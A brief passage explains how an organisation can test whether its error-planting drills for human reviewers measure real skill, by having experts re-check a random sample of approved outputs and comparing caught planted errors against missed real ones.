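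An organisation can check whether its drills measure the right skill by having experts re-examine a random sample of the outputs each reviewer approved. The drill scores are informative if the reviewers who catch the most planted errors also let through the fewest real ones. Otherwise, reviewers may only have learned to pass the drill.
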